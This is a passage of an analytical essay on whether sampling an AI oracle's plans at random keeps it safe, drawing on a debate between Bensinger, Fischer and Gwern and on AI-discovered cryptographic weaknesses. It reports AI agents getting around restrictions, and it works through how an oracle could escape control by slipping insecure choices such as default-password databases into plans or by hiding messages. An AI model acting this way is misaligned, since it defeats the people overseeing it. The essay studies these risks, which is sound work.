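A more direct criticism is that nobody picks plans at random. Nearly every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet nearly every published book is readable because people wrote them and publishers selected them. Developers similarly train AI models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they want. This should strongly favour the kinds of plans people make, which usually involve buying materials and hiring staff.

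The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when asked to cure cancer quickly, gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad described that goal to GPT-4o and asked whether it would give people tumours to achieve it. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that current models don't have to take a badly worded goal literally, but it is weak evidence about what they would do, because a model can disapprove of an action in conversation and still take it halfway through a long task. Anthropic's agents got around restrictions while doing ordinary work.

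Bensinger anticipates the point about human data and replies that a system can model people without resembling them, just as a weather model doesn't have to resemble a cloud. He thinks that most ways of being very good at imitation involve some alien process that is also good at many other things, and that human decency depends on complicated machinery in the brain that training doesn't reproduce. He admits in a footnote that neither a random plan nor a group of human geniuses is a particularly good approximation to machine learning. But he argues that we usually trust plans because they are weak or because people made them, and that neither reason will apply to advanced AI.

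This reply is only partly convincing, because a company carries out the plan, not the process that produced it. If an alien system accurately predicts how good engineers would build a bridge, it will produce an ordinary plan for a bridge. Imitation helps much less with a task no human has managed. Somebody then has to search among new plans for one that works, and the harder the search, the less the result needs to resemble anything people would write.

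The earlier upper bound on h, which is the harmful share of all outputs divided by the pass rate, quantifies this. Suppose that one in a billion of a trained model's plans is lethal. If one in a million achieves the goal, at most one successful plan in 1,000 is lethal. If only one in a billion achieves it, the bound is 100%, and human data no longer provides any guarantee that a successful plan is safe. Bensinger could therefore be right about brain emulation, and his critics right about nearly everything companies currently ask for.

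Researchers could test part of this by asking a model for plans for increasingly ambitious projects, without carrying any of them out. Experts could discard the plans that wouldn't work, and the researchers could then measure what share of the rest involve taking resources by force or avoiding human control. If that share stayed near zero until the projects became too ambitious for experts to judge, it would count against Bensinger's view, though the share could still rise sharply beyond that point.

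### Fischer's restriction

Fischer's method relies on dangerous outputs being rare, and he accepts that it fails for some goals. In the discussion below his post, he calls it overwhelmingly important not to use an untrustworthy oracle for goals where a large fraction of the satisfactory outputs would serve instrumental goals, such as freeing the oracle. He thinks all methods that avoid pushing for the best possible output share this limitation. His disagreement with Bensinger is therefore mostly about how many worthwhile goals are safe in this sense, not about what happens with the others.

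For almost any *pivotal act* (an action that would put humanity in a much safer position with respect to AI), one commenter doubted that dangerous outputs would be rare, arguing that most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world. The same commenter found random choice very useful for less ambitious goals. Another thought that a formally verified proof of a theorem was probably safe to request, but that proofs aren't pivotal. If both are right, the tasks that people who fear AI want done most are not the ones on which random choice works best.

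### Unsafe because of what is missing

In the same discussion, the writer Gwern made a separate argument that also applies to modest tasks. Fischer had assumed that dangerous outputs must be hard to produce. Gwern replied that there are vastly more ways to be insecure than secure, and that a single gap is enough to undo security, so a plan that nobody has worked hard to protect is unsafe by default.

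In Gwern's example, a careful team asks an oracle for a plan to cure cancer. The plan involves renting computers, storing results in databases and running copies of the oracle to supervise the work. The team requests the plan dozens of times, compares the versions, looks for hidden messages and examines the oracle's reasoning. It finds nothing suspicious because there is nothing to find. But no version of the plan includes changing the default passwords on the databases. Strangers soon get in and copy the oracle, and other people remove its safety training and ask it for whatever they like. The oracle had recognised the mistake as common but had no reason to mention it, because a leak doesn't interfere with curing cancer.

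Bensinger's argument assumes a goal so hard that harmless plans fail, while Gwern's assumes only a task that somebody could do insecurely, which describes most work on a computer. Evidence from generated code supports Gwern's premise, since most flaws in published applications were missing protections. But the harm from a missing protection depends on what the unprotected system contains, so this evidence doesn't show that the consequences are as large as those of a leaked superintelligence.

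Gwern added that a high h makes even a very slight bias dangerous. Suppose the oracle wants to escape but can influence only one choice without anyone noticing. It could pick the database MongoDB, which Gwern says came with default passwords, over PostgreSQL, which did not. Both are respectable products, and the oracle could honestly list the advantages of either.

A commenter objected that this gives the oracle more influence than Fischer's method would. Leaving it one bit of freedom there means letting it choose between two whole plans that chance has picked, and both might use the same database. Fischer agreed. Under that rule the chance of harm rises from h to 1 − (1 − h)², an increase of

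h(1 − h).

If half of all acceptable plans are insecure, the choice raises the risk from 50% to 75%. If one in a million is insecure, it raises the risk to about two in a million. The correction makes the oracle less powerful, but Gwern's main point still holds, because the same small freedom adds 25 percentage points of risk in the first case and only about one in a million in the second. The increase is greatest when h is one half. Above that, the bias adds less, but only because so many plans are already insecure.

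Fischer mostly accepts the distinction between planned harm and harm by omission. He replies that removing planned harm is still extremely useful, because there is then no superintelligent adversary to defend against. That leaves accidents and human attackers, which he considers much easier to protect against. In the cancer example, the team could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine.

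That would have worked, but Gwern doubts that people would do it. Few people would have expected companies to connect language models to the internet as freely as they have. Gwern describes the combined incentives and factions of humanity as a superintelligent adversary in their own right. Fischer concedes that his proposal doesn't solve this coordination problem.

Fischer is probably right on the technical question, since security engineers already know how to prevent default passwords, while nobody knows how to outwit a superintelligence. Gwern is more convincing about how often people take the precautions. A safeguard that everyone understands reduces harm only where someone has installed it and set it up correctly. Even at Anthropic, which specialises in AI safety, a configuration error allowed models to reach real systems during hacking tests.

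Some solutions leave out knowledge their users need, rather than security measures. Another commenter imagined giving James Watt, who improved the steam engine, a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity. The plant would be exactly what he asked for. Passwords and firewalls wouldn't protect him from the radioactivity, and he wouldn't know to ask about it. When a solution is further beyond its users' understanding, they need to be told about more of its dangers.

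### Hard proofs and harmless answers

Until recently, AI had rarely succeeded at tasks beyond human experts, so people had to argue about such successes in the abstract. In 2026 there are many examples in mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) mentions several from the few months up to late July. OpenAI's researchers used GPT to resolve the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed.

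Mathematicians had tried for decades to find these results, and reading them hurts nobody. Fischer measures difficulty by the fraction of possible texts that would succeed, and by that measure a correct proof is among the hardest outputs anyone has ever produced. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make an output dangerous.

The mathematical results don't refute Bensinger's argument, because a proof only has to be correct to succeed. No one has an interest in stopping it from being valid, and seizing resources can't make a false step true. Copying a brain, however, requires equipment owned by other people, who may object. No AI has yet carried out a plan on that scale, so the mathematical results support Fischer's restriction but don't test what happens outside it.

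Searching for a result also involves actions, however, and a system could in principle seize computers to extend its search. Anthropic describes one search in which Claude Mythos Preview did not do this. A researcher asked it to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Claude at first declared the task impossible and later proposed switching to another cipher, and the researcher had to tell it repeatedly to keep looking for something new. It then worked for days within the resources it had, at a cost of about $100,000, and found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

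Giving up is the opposite of what we would expect from step 5. But the researcher had already supplied what the search needed, and one example can't show what Claude would have done if more computing power had been just out of reach. Claude did work around obstacles on real websites, which is evidence for step 5.

### Correct answers that are dangerous

The same mathematical ability can find results that do threaten people. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure could be used in an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but nobody knew whether that was possible. Mythos Preview found one in about 60 hours. This reduced the expected work to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps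 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

Neither result endangered anyone, because nobody was using HAWK yet and the AES attack works on only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. But the HAWK case shows how little can separate a harmless theorem from an attack. A mathematician who asked only about symmetries of the structure underlying HAWK, with no interest in signatures, would have received the essential part of the same attack.

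More seriously, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint December statement that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some of the cryptography on which internet security depends is weaker than people had thought. These weaknesses are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public and say that the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected.

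For results like these, the choice among acceptable outputs hardly matters. Suppose the task is to find a practical way to break a cipher in use, and the stated harm is that someone reads other people's messages. Every correct answer would cause that harm if someone used it for that purpose, so h is 100% and the selection factor is 1. Picking an answer at random, asking several models to agree on one or requiring a formal proof would be no safer, and a proof would only assure an attacker that the method works. Halberstadt's remedy of asking questions with a single right answer fails here for the same reason as in the example of factoring a large number.

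Selection could still have happened earlier, when someone chose the question. In the July work it clearly did, because the researcher told Claude the goal was to find new attacks. The joint statement doesn't describe the instructions behind the later findings, but the companies explain that they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. These searches were therefore probably aimed at weaknesses too. They were not aimed at harm, since the researchers reported their findings to the government and restricted access to them.

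Controlling who may ask an AI to look for weaknesses in ciphers will prevent most of the danger if weaknesses are found only on request, but not if they also turn up in research on other subjects. Nobody has measured how often either kind of work produces a result that breaks a cipher in use. If the rate were one in 100 for searches for weaknesses and one in 100,000 for other mathematical research, searching would make a dangerous result 1,000 times as likely. But a million results on other subjects would still include about ten dangerous ones, and researchers might publish them without noticing the danger.

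In November, Anthropic shared with cryptographers a set of results that weakened one kind of cryptography and supported another. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, describes one result as a new quantum attack on certain problems with extra mathematical structure, of the kind that several new standards rely on. The attack is far too slow to use against those standards at present. Other results strengthened the theoretical case for methods without that structure. Whether a result weakened or supported a method depended on what was true. The statement says that the December weaknesses are unrelated to this work.

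To do harm, a weakness on paper also has to reach someone who can use it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and one fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal it. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) notes that the National Security Agency on its own called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a statement by three agencies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The two descriptions are compatible if the weaknesses are real but still take too much computing power to exploit, though neither statement gives enough detail to confirm this.

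The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI chose suit this kind of harm. They are keeping their methods secret, tightening security around their most capable models and trying to stop those models from helping anyone else develop attacks. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Secrecy only delays the harm, because the weaknesses are mathematical and another laboratory could discover them. Replacing the vulnerable cryptography protects new messages no matter who finds the weaknesses, but not messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.
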